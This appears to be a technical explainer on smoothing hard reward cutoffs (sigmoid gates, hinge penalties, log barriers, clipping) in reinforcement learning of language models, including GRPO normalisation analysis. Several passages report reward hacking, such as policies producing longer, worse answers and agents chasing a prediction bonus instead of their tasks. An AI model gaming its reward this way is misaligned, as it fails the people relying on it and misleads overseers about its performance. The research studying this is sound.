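# Smooth replacements for hard reward cutoffs: sigmoid gates, hinge penalties, log barriers and clipping

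## What is a hard reward gate, and what can replace it?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are the words of a response. In training, the policy produces a response, a scoring procedure gives the response a single number called the reward, and an optimiser shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with higher rewards. A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and safe therefore has to combine both goals into one number.

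Sometimes a simple check can supply the reward, such as whether a final answer matches the known one. Where no such check exists, developers train a reward model, a second network that scores responses the way people would rank them. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons to train the reward models for its chat models. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses.

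*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one of two widely used algorithms for turning rewards into updates. PPO weights each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy, and it needs an additional trained network, the value model, to estimate the expected outcome.

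*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value model. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt (64 in that paper) and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, each response is therefore judged only against the others for the same prompt.

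Both algorithms optimize whatever the reward measures, including its mistakes. Reward hacking is when a policy exploits flaws in the reward at the expense of the behaviour the developers wanted. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO on the unaltered output of a reward model. The reward kept climbing while the answers got worse and more than doubled in length. At the end, a judge model rated them above the starting model's answers in fewer than 1 percent of comparisons.

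### A cutoff in the reward

A hard gate is a rule that pays a reward in full if some score clears a cutoff and withholds it otherwise. Call the score that the rule checks the gate score, s, the cutoff c, and the reward at stake R:

reward = R if s ≥ c, and 0 if s < c

Meta used a hard reward gate to train Llama 2. Earlier research had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict (detailed instructions for making a bomb can be helpful but unsafe), so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. During PPO, the reward was the helpfulness score unless Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses or the response's safety score was below 0.15. In those cases, the reward was the safety score. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below that cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses. During training, Meta passed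 the chosen score through a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches scores near 0 and 1. It then rescaled the results and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Under the published rule, a tiny difference in safety score can change the reward sharply (own calculation, before the rescaling). Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt both score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.149 for safety and the other 0.151. The first gets a reward of −1.74 and the second gets 2.20, though no real scorer can tell two such responses apart. Clearing the safety cutoff can also lower the reward. If both responses had scored 0.1 for helpfulness, the second would have received −2.20, less than the first. Llama 2's rule also departs from the bare definition, because a failing response still gets a higher reward for a higher safety score, although its helpfulness score is ignored.

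For Llama 3, Meta switched to direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on preference pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this took less compute than PPO and worked better, especially for following instructions. But several methods from 2026 still use a hard gate.

Developers accept the sudden drop in reward at a hard gate because the obvious alternative, a weighted sum, lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem for rubric rewards, where a judge checks a response against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. Suppose a critical criterion has weight 3 and five minor ones have weight 1 each (own example). A response that meets only the five minor criteria earns 5/8, while one that meets the critical criterion and a single minor one earns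 4/8, so training on that reward favours the response that fails the critical criterion.

A hard gate prevents high scores on some criteria from making up for failure on an essential one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the whole reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more of them are only partly met. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by several 0-or-1 checks for reward hacking, so a single failed check makes the whole reward zero. In *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), a policy that adjusts a dialogue model's prompts gets no reward when a critical safety metric misses a threshold such as 0.8, however good the answer is otherwise.

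Correctness can be the gate score too. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trains models on mathematical proofs and gives zero reward for a wrong result. A right one receives 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4), where p is a judge's mark from 1 to 5 for the reasoning. The problems state the claim to be proved, so without the gate a model could copy the conclusion, pad it with invalid steps and still be rewarded for a decent reasoning mark. The min in the formula is one of the softer devices described below. It caps the reward, so a mark of 5 earns no more than a mark of 4.

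A hard gate works poorly when very few responses pass it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, reports that the hacking stopped once the bonuses for good working habits depended on a correct answer, but adds that the gate has to be open on a meaningful share of attempts. Enough attempts qualified in that project because it graded correctness with partial credit. On a task so hard that nearly every attempt scores zero, the gate withholds the bonuses almost every time, and the policy has little to learn from.

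### Four replacements

A soft gate replaces the step with a continuous function, so scores near the cutoff earn part of the reward. The formulas below assume that the gate score s should be at least c.

The sigmoid gate multiplies the reward by an S-shaped curve centred on the cutoff:

R · σ((s − c)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The temperature τ is the width of the curve in units of the gate score. As τ shrinks to zero, the curve turns back into the step.

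The hinge penalty leaves the reward alone on the permitted side and deducts an amount proportional to the violation on the other, at a rate λ that the developer picks:

R − λ · max(0, c − s)

With a log barrier the developer adds a logarithm of the distance to the cutoff:

R + log(s − c)/t, for s > c

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as s approaches c from above. The constant t is the barrier sharpness, and a larger t lets the policy get closer to the limit before the term significantly affects the reward.

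A clipped reward has no separate R. The score is itself the reward, up to a ceiling, which for comparison with the other forms can sit at the cutoff:

min(s, c)

Fu and colleagues tried a ceiling of this kind, min(r, 5.0), on the output of their reward model. A saturating reward also limits high scores, but it flattens gradually instead of abruptly, so further gains add almost nothing to the reward.

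| Form | Value far below the cutoff | Slope at the cutoff | Value far above the cutoff | Defined on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid gate | Close to 0 | R/(4τ) | Close to R | Yes |
| Hinge penalty | Falls in a straight line, without a floor | λ just below, 0 just above | R | Yes |
| Log barrier | None | Grows without bound as s nears c from above | R plus a slowly growing logarithm | No, only above the cutoff |
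| Clipped reward | The score itself | 1 just below, 0 just above | c | Yes |

The four replacements treat a near miss differently. Suppose a response scores 0.78 when the cutoff is 0.8 and the full reward is 1, with τ = 0.05, λ = 5 and t = 20 (own calculation). A hard gate gives it 0, the sigmoid gate 0.40, the hinge penalty 0.90, and clipping 0.78. The log barrier is undefined because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. Near-miss credit is the reward a soft gate gives a response that fails the cutoff, and here it ranges from 0.40 to 0.90.

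Responses that pass do not all get the full reward either. At a score of 0.95, the hinge penalty gives a reward of 1, the sigmoid gate gives 0.95, and the log barrier gives 0.91. A response exactly at the cutoff gets half the reward from a sigmoid gate at any temperature.

### What the smoothing acts on

Papers in this area often use the terms "soft gate", "clipping" and "temperature" for operations on different quantities. The examples so far operate on the reward of a single response, as does Fu and colleagues' own method. They subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from the response's score and pass the difference through a sigmoid. The reference answer's score serves as the cutoff, so the cutoff varies from prompt to prompt.

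A limit can also apply to a policy's average cost instead of to each response. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) limits the expected total cost over a run. In one of its simulations, an agent collects apples in a field that also contains bombs, and the limit on its expected bomb count, with later bombs counting for less, is 0.1. An occasional bomb is therefore acceptable if most runs have none. The hard version of such a rule adds 0 to the objective when the average cost J is within its limit and minus infinity when it is not. *IPO* replaces that step with log(limit − J)/t, which is the log barrier from above with the sign reversed, since a cost has to stay below its limit.

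The third quantity is PPO's probability ratio, which is the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schulman and colleagues clip this ratio to a band around 1, for example from 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to push it further in one update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with that band reached an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 without any restraint. More recent work smooths this clip too. Denisov, Glazyrina and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Gate Functions in Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compare a sigmoid with three other curves that gradually reduce the influence of extreme ratios. They call these curves gates and give them a temperature τ, but they multiply by τ where the formula above divides by it, so a larger τ makes their gates sharper.

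Only the operations on a response's reward and on a policy's average cost are reward gates, because they change what training rewards. Operations on the probability ratio control how large a step the optimiser takes once the rewards are fixed. The two choices are independent. For example, Denisov and colleagues smooth the ratio but still use a stepped reward, with 1 or 0 for the answer and 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for the format.

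### A toy problem

A problem with one variable makes the reward gates easy to compare (all figures for it are own calculations). Let x be the level of some behaviour, say how much an answer flatters the user, and let the ungated reward be

4x − x²

The reward for an amount x of the behaviour is 4x − x², which rises to a maximum of 4 at x = 2 and then falls. The developers want x to be at most 1 because they do not trust the reward beyond that level. A hard gate leaves the reward unchanged up to x = 1 and sets it to zero above that, so the best x becomes 1, where the reward is 3.

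The reward still rises at a slope of 2 as x reaches the limit, so the ungated formula would pay 3.19 for x = 1.1. Any replacement for the step has to deal with that temptation. Since x has to stay below its limit, the signs turn round here too:

- sigmoid gate: (4x − x²) · σ((1 − x)/τ)
- hinge penalty: 4x − x² − λ · max(0, x − 1)
- log barrier: 4x − x² + log(1 − x)/t, for x < 1
- clipped reward: min(4x − x², 3), a ceiling on the reward with no direct hold on x

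In the toy example, the reward also depends heavily on whether the limit applies to each response or to the average. A policy that produces x = 0.5 half the time and x = 1.5 the other half has an average of exactly 1, so it meets a limit on the average and, with no other gate, gets an average reward of 2.75 per response. Under a per-response limit, half of its responses are violations, and a hard gate cuts its average reward to 0.875.

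## How does the shape of a reward reach the policy?

All four replacements turn a score into a reward. The optimiser uses only a few sampled responses and the reward each one received, not the formula that produced the rewards, so the shape of the function matters only to the extent that it changes those rewards.

### Why a step is legitimate

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, and r(y) the reward for that response. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

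J = Σ π(y) · r(y)

Training changes the policy's parameters, the weights of the network, in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient ∇J, the list of J's slopes with respect to each parameter. The parameters affect how likely a response is, but not what reward it would get, so the derivative falls only on π:

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y)

Nobody can sum over every possible response. The identity ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y) turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

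∇J = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

Statisticians call ∇log π(y) the score function (it is unrelated to the gate score). It is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. A policy-gradient method samples some responses, computes this direction for each, multiplies it by the reward and averages the results. The formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative. *GradAlign* (2026) states the same convention for GRPO, treating the sampled rewards and their mean and standard deviation as constants.

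A hard gate is therefore a valid reward. Although r jumps at the cutoff, J does not, because a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in how often responses land on each side. Policies also learn from hard gates in practice. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, used GRPO to train models for both correctness and a secondary property such as brevity, and rewarded the secondary property only if the answer was correct. With this gate, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 percent of problems within four attempts, against 22.0 percent when the two rewards were added. This shows that a hard gate can work, but not whether it works better than a soft gate, which was not part of the comparison.

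PPO and GRPO do not send gradients back through the scorer, so keeping the reward differentiable is not in itself a reason to smooth a gate on individual responses. It would be a reason for a method that did send gradients through the scorer. It is also a reason when the limit applies to an average cost, because the gate then acts after the averaging, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient of the average cost by the gate's slope. A step's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so a step would give the optimiser no direction to follow.

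### Only differences between rewards count

Adding the same constant b to every reward leaves the gradient unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the extra term is b · Σ∇π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0. This is why PPO and GRPO can subtract an expected or average reward to get an advantage. A gate therefore influences the policy only through differences in reward among the responses the policy is likely to produce.

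Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. If V is the expected reward for one prompt and STD is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy, then

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ is the largest sensitivity of the network's raw outputs to its parameters. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 (any bounded range would work) and that the model generates text token by token, using a softmax to convert its raw outputs to probabilities. It applies to the exact expected gradient for a single prompt. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each iteration, before the policy has changed.

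A small spread in rewards forces the gradient to be small, whatever the average reward. A prompt on which every likely response fails therefore gives almost no gradient, even though the policy has yet to learn how to solve it. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large spread does not guarantee a large gradient.

Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much training changed its reward was 0.48 for PPO, against 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. To test whether unlucky sampling was the cause, they also built small classification tasks where they could compute the expected gradient exactly. Progress on the low-spread inputs was still extremely slow. Raising the learning rate did not help on NarrativeQA,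 because it enlarges every prompt's contribution and leaves those of the low-spread prompts just as negligible by comparison. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning did help, because it gave the model some better responses to compare.

In a follow-up on reward models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. The paper also tests a reward made by squeezing the values of its ground-truth reward together without changing their order. This squeezed reward ranked every pair of responses correctly, but its variance was only 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for five learned reward models. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on it improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate rewards with more variance.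 A soft gate can similarly keep all responses in the right order but slow training if it gives the likely ones rewards that are too close together.

### Reach against strength

An example with normally distributed scores shows how a gate's width affects the gradient (all figures for it are own calculations). Suppose the gate scores of a policy's responses have mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is a number here and not the sigmoid function. The cutoff is c, and a pass earns 1. Under a step, the expected reward is the probability of passing,

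Φ((μ − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For the soft gate, the algebra is easiest with a normal-shaped curve, Φ((s − c)/τ). It is almost a sigmoid: a sigmoid gate with a temperature of τ/1.702 differs from it by less than 0.01 at every score. The value of this curve at a score s is also the probability that s would clear the cutoff after the addition of random noise with standard deviation τ. Averaging the gate over the policy's responses therefore gives the probability that score plus noise clears the cutoff. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the expected reward is

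Φ((μ − c)/√(σ² + τ²))

Softening the gate has the same effect on the expected reward as keeping the step and adding noise to the scores. The policy's randomness already smooths the step over a width of σ, and a gate of width τ increases that to √(σ² + τ²).

The policy learns from the slope of the expected reward, which is how fast that reward rises as μ increases. Let σ = 1 and τ = 2. When μ is three units below the cutoff, the slope is about 0.0044 under the step and 0.073 under the soft gate, roughly sixteen times as much. When μ is at the cutoff, the step gives the larger slope, 0.40 compared with 0.18. The soft gate's slope is smaller than the step's within about 1.4 units of the cutoff and larger beyond that.

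The curves are symmetrical, so the same figures hold above the cutoff. A policy whose mean is three units above c gets almost no gradient from the step but still gets 0.073 from the soft gate. That gradient is useful only if the gate score is still worth raising above the cutoff.

### Groups of eight

These slopes are averages over unlimited samples, but GRPO compares only a few responses at a time. Three units below the cutoff, a response passes with probability 0.00135. In a group of eight, the probability that none passes is (1 − 0.00135)⁸, or about 99 percent. All eight rewards are then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no update. About one group in 93 contains a pass, and the passing response then gets an advantage of 2.65 while the other seven get −0.38 each.

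Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly what such a group contributes when every reward is 0 or 1. If k of G responses pass, the GRPO update is

(√(k(G − k))/G) · (average score function of the passes − average score function of the failures)

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is largest when half the responses pass and zero when all or none do. If each response passes with probability p, the factor for a group of G responses is zero with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

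The problem is common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44 percent of the problems would give no update. Larger groups help only up to a point, because the model solved 11.2 percent of the problems in either all 64 attempts or none. The problem can also grow during training. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent as Qwen2.5-7B trained on a 0-or-1 reward, because a better model produces more groups in which every answer is right.

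A soft gate can break these ties only if it acts on a graded score, such as a safety score or a length, where a response can narrowly miss the cutoff. If a checker marks each final answer 0 or 1, smoothing the gate still yields only two values, and a group in which all answers are wrong still provides no learning signal.

### What group normalisation cancels

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how a hard cutoff compares with a soft gate. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that as groups grow, GRPO's update approaches the ordinary policy gradient divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so for a given prompt the division rescales the update without changing its direction.

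If that limit applies, the 2023 theorem no longer forces the update towards zero: dividing its bound by STD leaves STD^(−1/3), which grows as the spread shrinks. In the normal example, very large groups would give these figures (own calculation, with σ = 1 and τ = 2):

| Mean score | Gate | Slope | Standard deviation of rewards | Slope after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below the cutoff | Step | 0.0044 | 0.037 | 0.12 |
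| 3 below the cutoff | Soft | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.92 |
| At the cutoff | Step | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| At the cutoff | Soft | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

After GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the soft gate gives a larger push than the step, even at the cutoff. Before the division, its push there is smaller only because its rewards vary less. Once that difference in scale is removed, the push depends on how closely the rewards follow the gate scores across responses, and a gently sloping gate follows them more closely than a step does. This closer correlation also explains most of the difference further below the cutoff. Three units below it, the soft gate's rewards have only twice the spread of the step's, but they correlate far more strongly with the scores.

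With eight responses per group, the step does much worse than the table suggests. Its average push falls from 0.12 to about 0.012 because nearly all its groups provide no learning signal.

The scale of a sigmoid's tail cancels in the same way. Far below the cutoff, a sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential, which splits into two factors:

e^((s − c)/τ) = e^((μ − c)/τ) · e^((s − μ)/τ)

The first factor depends on how far the policy as a whole is from the cutoff. It may be tiny, but it is the same for every response in the group, so dividing by the group's standard deviation removes it. The second factor depends on how the responses compare with one another, and the temperature still affects it.

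Take eight responses that score 1.6, 2.1, 2.5, 2.8, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9 and 4.4 units below the cutoff. All of them fail. The last column of the table gives the group's push on μ, the average of each response's advantage times its distance from the mean score (own calculation):

| Gate | Standard deviation of rewards | Advantage of the best | Second best | Worst | Push on μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
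| Sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 0.00000004 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.38 | 0.53 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.5 | 0.012 | 2.46 | 0.51 | −0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 2 | 0.066 | 1.80 | 1.03 | −1.38 | 0.87 |

Lowering τ from 2 to 0.1 shrinks the spread of the rewards by a factor of more than a million but reduces the push on μ by less than half. Temperature mainly affects which responses have positive advantages: the four best at τ = 2, but only the best one at τ = 0.1, where the advantages are nearly the same as if that response alone had passed a hard gate. In groups of two, temperature makes no difference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the better response gets +1 and the other gets −1 under any gate that rises with the score.

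The reward's scale still affects the update in two cases. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the push on μ in the example would drop from 0.057 at τ = 2 to 0.00000002 at τ = 0.1. Implementations that do divide add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.000001, the best response's advantage at τ = 0.1 drops from 2.65 to 0.09. A very sharp sigmoid therefore mainly favors the best response in the group at moderate distances from the cutoff and acts like a step at larger ones.

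### The cost of amplifying small differences

Normalisation enlarges differences between scores, including meaningless ones such as the gap between the safety scores of 0.149 and 0.151 in the Llama 2 example. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a case in image generation where a reward model gave nearly identical scores to all the images in a group and GRPO turned the tiny gaps into large updates. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Softening a gate moves training from the sparse, noise-free case towards the learned-reward case, because it replaces many exact ties with small differences that may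 not be real.

The most direct evidence of harm comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent received 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small bonus for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the difference in reward between attempts came from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the bonus's coefficient. The three runs, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, all collapsed to final success rates of 1 percent or less, while the agents' predictions became nearly perfect. Removing only the division restored the success rate to the level of training without the bonus.

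Wang's bonus was not a soft gate, and agents could raise it by seeking out predictable situations instead of doing the task. But the same algebra applies to near-miss credit. When no response in a group passes, GRPO cancels the credit's scale, so making the credit small does not guarantee a small effect. The effect on the policy depends largely on whether a response can earn the credit without getting closer to a real pass.

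Rewarding genuine partial success can also delay learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policies that start out much more likely to produce a mediocre response than the best one. In their simulations, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there, because the update for each response is proportional to its current probability. When the mediocre response also earned −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

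Shang and colleagues then tested the idea with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts that each carried two formatting constraints. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that a response met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if it met both. When the model could already meet one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. They also found uneven pairs for which partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's starting probabilities of meeting each constraint do not alone determine which reward works.

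### Hinge, clip and barrier on either side of the cutoff

For normally distributed scores, the slope of the expected reward with respect to μ equals the average slope of the reward curve over the policy's responses. If R is the same for every response, a hinge penalty has slope λ below the cutoff and 0 above it, so the slope of the expected reward is λ times the share of responses below the cutoff. This slope is almost exactly λ when μ is three units below the cutoff, λ/2 when μ is at the cutoff, and 0.0013λ when μ is three units above it (own calculation). Unlike the sigmoid's signal, the hinge's does not weaken as μ falls further below the cutoff.

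Under GRPO, λ cancels too. In the group of eight above, a hinge penalty of any steepness gives the best response an advantage of 1.60 and the worst −1.60. The steepness matters only if R varies between responses, because λ then sets how much a violation counts relative to those differences.

A clipped reward with its ceiling at the cutoff is the same function as a hinge penalty with λ = 1 and R = c, since c − max(0, c − s) = min(s, c). The two therefore produce identical updates when the score is the whole reward. All responses above the ceiling tie exactly, so a group containing only such responses provides no learning signal. A gradually saturating reward leaves small differences between these responses, which GRPO enlarges again. Saturation therefore restrains a policy less under GRPO than the flat reward curve suggests.

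The log barrier provides a signal only when the score s is above the cutoff c. Its slope is 1/(t · (s − c)), which for t = 20 is 0.05 one unit above the cutoff and 0.5 a tenth of a unit above it. Because the barrier is undefined below the cutoff, a single failing response makes the whole group's mean reward undefined. Even a policy whose average score is three units above the cutoff would produce such a response in about one of every 93 groups of eight.

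A barrier on the average cost avoids that problem as long as the average stays within its limit. Its gradient is the negative policy gradient of the cost multiplied by 1/(t · (limit − J)), where J is now the average cost. With t = 20 and the limit of 0.1 from the apple-and-bomb simulation, this factor is 1 when the average cost is 0.05 and 5 when it is 0.09.

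## What does a sigmoid gate reward that a step does not?

A hard gate depends only on which side of the cutoff a response falls on. A sigmoid gate also depends on how far the response is from the cutoff. A failing response gets more reward the closer it is to passing, and a passing response gets more the further it is past the cutoff.

### The curve, piece by piece

The gate's value is σ(z), where z = (s − c)/τ is the distance of the gate score s from the cutoff c in units of the temperature τ. The slope with respect to z is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which is largest at the cutoff, where it equals 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. One unit of s is 1/τ units of z, so the slope with respect to s at the cutoff is 1/(4τ), or R/(4τ) when the gate multiplies a reward R. Halving the temperature doubles this slope and halves the range of scores over which the curve is steep.

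| Distance from the cutoff | −3τ | −2τ | −τ | 0 | τ | 2τ | 3τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of R | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Well below the cutoff, σ(z) is almost equal to e^z, so each further τ of shortfall divides the reward by about 2.7, but the reward never reaches zero. Well above the cutoff, the reward falls short of R by a fraction of about e^(−z). A response must clear the cutoff by 2.2τ to earn 90 percent of R and by 4.6τ to earn 99 percent.

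The extra credit above the cutoff makes sense if the scorer is noisy, because a response that passes by a wide margin is more likely to be a true pass. But if raising the gate score lowers R, the extra credit leads the policy to give up some R for a margin that the original rule did not require.

### Softening only one side

Other curves avoid that drawback by giving the full reward from the cutoff onwards. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example called tolerance, the function behind most rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of benchmark tasks for simulated bodies. Without a margin, tolerance is a hard gate that returns 1 when a quantity such as height or speed lies within given bounds and 0 otherwise. If the developer sets a margin, the value declines gradually outside the bounds and reaches a chosen level at the margin's edge. Seven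 curve shapes are available, three of which fall to zero. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve and a level of 0.1 at the margin's edge, the function returns 0.56 halfway across the margin (own calculation).

A developer can soften one requirement and leave another hard. In *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020), the reward for a simulated one-legged hopper is a torso-height term multiplied by a forward-speed term. The height term has no margin, so the whole reward is zero whenever the torso is below 0.7. The speed term has a target of 2 and a margin of 2, so a slow hopper still earns more reward by speeding up.

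*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses half a sigmoid for a similar purpose. Its policy controls the magnets that shape the plasma in a fusion experiment, and the reward depends on the distance from the target shape. The reward is twice the lower half of the sigmoid, so it is 1 at the target, 0.37 at 4 centimetres (own calculation) and 0.1 at 8 centimetres.

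A reward can also vary only on the passing side of the cutoff. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trains language models to predict durations, and one of its rewards is 1 − (error/δ)^α within a tolerance δ and 0 outside it. A prediction whose error is half the tolerance earns 0.5 with α = 1 and 0.75 with α = 2. More accurate predictions within the tolerance earn more, but near misses earn nothing, so a group of predictions that all fall outside the tolerance still provides no learning signal.

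### Where the policy settles

The toy problem shows how these shapes move the best choice of x. With the ungated reward 4x − x² and the limit x = 1, these values of x maximise the gated reward (own calculation):

| Gate | Best x | Ungated reward there | Gate value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 3.00 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 0.99 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 0.78 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
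| Sigmoid, τ = 0.25 | 0.74 | 2.41 | 0.74 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.68 | 0.57 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 1 | 1.13 | 3.25 | 0.47 |

A moderately soft gate keeps the policy further below the limit than necessary. At the limit, x = 1, the gate halves the reward, so reducing x gains more through the gate than it loses in ungated reward. A very soft gate barely changes as x crosses the limit, so the policy goes over it because the ungated reward is still rising.

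The best x is where a small increase raises the ungated reward by the same percentage as it lowers the gate:

(4 − 2x)/(4x − x²) = (1 − σ((1 − x)/τ))/τ

At the limit the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 1/(2τ). They are equal when τ = 0.75, so the policy stays within the limit at temperatures below 0.75 and exceeds it at temperatures above. For any ungated reward R with a single best x like this one, the temperature has to be below R/(2R′), where R′ is the slope of R and both are measured at the limit. The faster R rises at the limit relative to its value there, the sharper the gate has to be. Developers rarely know R′ in advance, because it depends on what the policy learns during training.

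Unlike the sigmoid, which keeps x below the limit of 1, the tolerance function with a Gaussian shape puts the best x slightly above it. With a level of 0.1 at the margin, the best x is 1.01 for a margin of 0.25, 1.03 for 0.5 and 1.12 for 1 (own calculation). The Gaussian curve is flat where it leaves the limit, so the first small step over loses almost no reward, and the policy always takes it. A straight-line decline to zero has a corner at the limit, which holds x at exactly 1 for any margin up to 1.5.

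### Multiplying and adding

So far the gate has multiplied the other reward. A developer could instead add it as a bonus:

4x − x² + w · σ((1 − x)/τ)

With w = 1 and τ = 0.1, the policy earns the most by ignoring the limit. It earns 4.00 at x = 2, despite collecting almost none of the bonus, but at most 3.52 near the limit (own calculation). Only a bonus above about 1.6 keeps it below the limit. Under the multiplying gate, the policy earns 0.0002 at x = 2. Multiplication scales the loss with the other reward, R, so a moderately larger R cannot make up for failing the gate.

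Close to the cutoff, however, a sigmoid gate still allows some of that compensation. With a cutoff of 0.8 and τ = 0.05, a response that narrowly fails with a score of 0.78 and has R = 1 earns 0.40, while one that passes at 0.85 with R = 0.5 earns 0.37 (own calculation). A hard gate would give them 0 and 0.5. Far below the cutoff, each time the score drops by another τ, a response needs about 2.7 times the R to earn the same reward.

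Group normalisation weakens the multiplying gate further. Suppose four responses to one prompt all have a safety score of 0.5, and helpfulness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The same gate multiplies each reward by 0.0025, but normalisation cancels this common factor. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as without a gate (own calculation). A hard gate would give no update. On a prompt that draws only unsafe responses, a sigmoid gate can therefore train the policy to be more helpful while it stays just as unsafe.

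Multiplying several sigmoid gates together also reduces the reward of responses that pass every check. Five gates at 0.9 each leave 59 percent of the reward, and a response exactly at all five cutoffs keeps 3 percent. To keep 90 percent, a response has to clear every cutoff by about 3.8τ, compared with 2.2τ for one gate (own calculation).

The plasma controller combines its three components with a smooth approximation to the minimum, so the weakest component has the most influence. The usual form of that function is an average in which each component r has weight e^(αr), and the controller sets α to −5. With this function, five components at 0.9 give 0.9, while their product is 0.59. If one component is 0.1 and the other four are 1, the result is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the product and 0.82 for a plain average (own calculation).

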